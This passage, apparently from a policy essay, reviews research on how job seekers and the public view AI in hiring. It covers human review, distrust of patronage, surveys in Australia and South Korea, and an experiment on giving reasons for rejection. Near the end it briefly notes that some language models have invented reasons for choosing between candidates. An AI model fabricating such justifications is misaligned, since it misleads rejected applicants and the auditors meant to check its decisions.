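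Job seekers didn't place more value on the right to a review after rejection when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that they didn't want it mainly to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value the right partly because it treats them with respect. But they accept that people may have expected reviews to work less well in a bad system, or taken the offer of a review as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied.

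A popular safeguard isn't necessarily effective. Applicants who know only that a human decides could be satisfied even if that person approves 200 AI scores in an afternoon. Agencies that provided only the safeguards applicants liked best might neglect bias audits, which were the least popular feature but are the kind of check most likely to expose a hidden bonus for party members.

Human review may also matter less to people who depend on the state for an income. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that many British participants in research on AI in welfare decisions preferred human case workers even if AI was just as fast and accurate. Telling people that they could appeal to a human increased trust slightly but hardly changed their overall view. Unlike a rejected job seeker, who can apply elsewhere, a benefit claimant may have to pay the rent during an appeal.

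### Do people who distrust officials prefer software?

If software protects people from patronage, those with the most reason to fear officials' prejudice should like it best. Irlenbusch and colleagues review several studies that partly support this. Women were more likely to prefer AI if they had experienced discrimination at work or believed that AI could reduce bias. They also preferred an algorithm more when the alternative was a man. Other research suggests that high performers may prefer algorithms because they seem meritocratic, while weaker performers prefer recruiters who might consider their personal characteristics.

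But people who fear one kind of human evaluator don't always prefer AI. One study in the same review found that people generally preferred a female evaluator to AI. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money. More than 60 percent chose the algorithm, but concern about biased decisions did not explain their choice.

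Opinions also depend on what people are comparing. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. People who first thought about AI became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who first thought about human discrimination became less worried about AI. A government could therefore make its software more popular, without improving it, by reminding people of past nepotism.

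These studies are the closest available test of the case against patronage, but they mostly concern discrimination. A woman who fears a sexist interviewer can reasonably hope that software won't know her sex. But if a candidate thinks the ministry gives jobs to party members, she could reject selection by both officials and software, because the ministry may control the software too.

A survey could separate these reactions by describing panels with and without members chosen by the minister, and software controlled by either the ministry or an independent commission. If people who distrust officials preferred the software only when the commission controlled it, they would want independence more than AI.

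### Opinion in Australia and South Korea

In surveys by Australia's Community and Public Sector Union, 85 percent of respondents were uneasy about AI in hiring and 77 percent worried it might damage public trust, CareerSpot reports. The union represents public employees and was campaigning for strict oversight of AI, so it had an interest in the result. People who answer a union's survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, and CareerSpot does not give the number of respondents or the questions.

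The union had grounds for concern, since review committees had overturned 11 promotions after the automated round at Services Australia. The union's deputy secretary, Rebecca Fawcett, told a parliamentary inquiry that filtering candidates with AI was "inappropriate and should not be occurring". The government also has an interest, because as an employer it wants to save time. Patrick Gorman, the assistant minister for the public service, warned that resisting AI could leave the public sector behind.

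The South Korean state has promoted blind hiring, which hides details of candidates' backgrounds from recruiters, as a way to make selection fair. Supporters of AI hiring can also argue that it makes selection fair. *Institutional complexity and technology governance* (Lim and Lee, 2026) followed 111 Korean firms from 2018 to 2022 and found that those with blind hiring were significantly more likely to adopt AI. Firms with more applicants per job were also more likely to adopt it, which suggests that efficiency mattered too.

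The firms may have seen AI as the next step towards impartial selection. They may also have wanted another source of information after blind hiring removed some. Lim and Lee studied what employers adopted, so their results don't show whether applicants accepted these methods. Applicants might well accept blind hiring without accepting AI, because they can easily understand which details a form leaves out but not how a model scores the rest.

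### Disliking AI and applying anyway

People often tolerate a procedure they dislike. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. But in the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, applications fell by less than five percentage points. Avery and colleagues found that telling real applicants that AI would score their answers made no clear difference to how many finished.

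Job seekers can also doubt that AI hiring is legitimate and still intend to apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, those surveyed by Wang and colleagues rated its legitimacy at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply at 3.24. About 8 percent had doubts but intended to apply anyway. They may have needed a job or thought other employers would be no better.

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78 percent of the applicants chose an AI interviewer, but this doesn't prove they approved of it, since they may have chosen it for convenience. Surveys may overstate demand for human review, because respondents can ask for it without waiting the weeks a real appeal can take. A foreign ministry should be especially careful about treating a large number of applications as approval of its selection process, because someone who wants to be a diplomat has nowhere else to apply.

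### What losers accept

Successful candidates are poor judges of a selection procedure because they have an obvious reason to think it recognised their ability. Some studies cited by Malin and colleagues found that people disliked AI selection whether or not it accepted them. But only rejected candidates have to accept an unfavourable result, and Wang and colleagues cite older research in which fair procedures mattered most to people with bad outcomes.

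Malin and colleagues asked 921 Austrians to imagine that they had applied for a job as a senior marketing manager, had an unpleasant application process and been rejected by email. In the scenario, either an AI or a human interviewed them and chose who advanced to the next round. Half the emails gave no reason for the rejection, and the rest explained that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, had held senior management posts and knew the industry.

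| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI, no reason | AI, with reason | Human, no reason | Human, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Personal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Giving a reason for the rejection raised the AI's ratings to about the same level as those of a human who gave none, and slightly higher for personal treatment and willingness to recommend the employer. A reason helped the AI more than the human on every measure, but the difference was statistically clear only for ratings of the outcome and personal treatment. No average rating reached the middle of the scale, perhaps partly because the imaginary interview had gone badly. People resented the rejection less when they were given a reason,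 but most probably still didn't think it was fair.

Participants had no way to check whether the reason was true. An LLM could write polite, specific rejection letters to thousands of candidates, and some models have invented reasons for choosing between equally qualified people. Candidates who lost posts because of a hidden bonus for party affiliation could all receive convincing explanations, and might complain less than candidates who were rejected honestly but given no reason.

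A reason like "at least 15 years of experience" can still protect candidates if they can compare it with the published criteria and ask an independent reviewer to check it against the winner's file. Agencies should therefore survey rejected candidates after they have seen the reasons for their rejection, and survey those who appeal a second time, after their appeal is decided. They should also compare the answers with auditors' findings, since high ratings from rejected candidates would be a warning sign if auditors had found the scores wrong.
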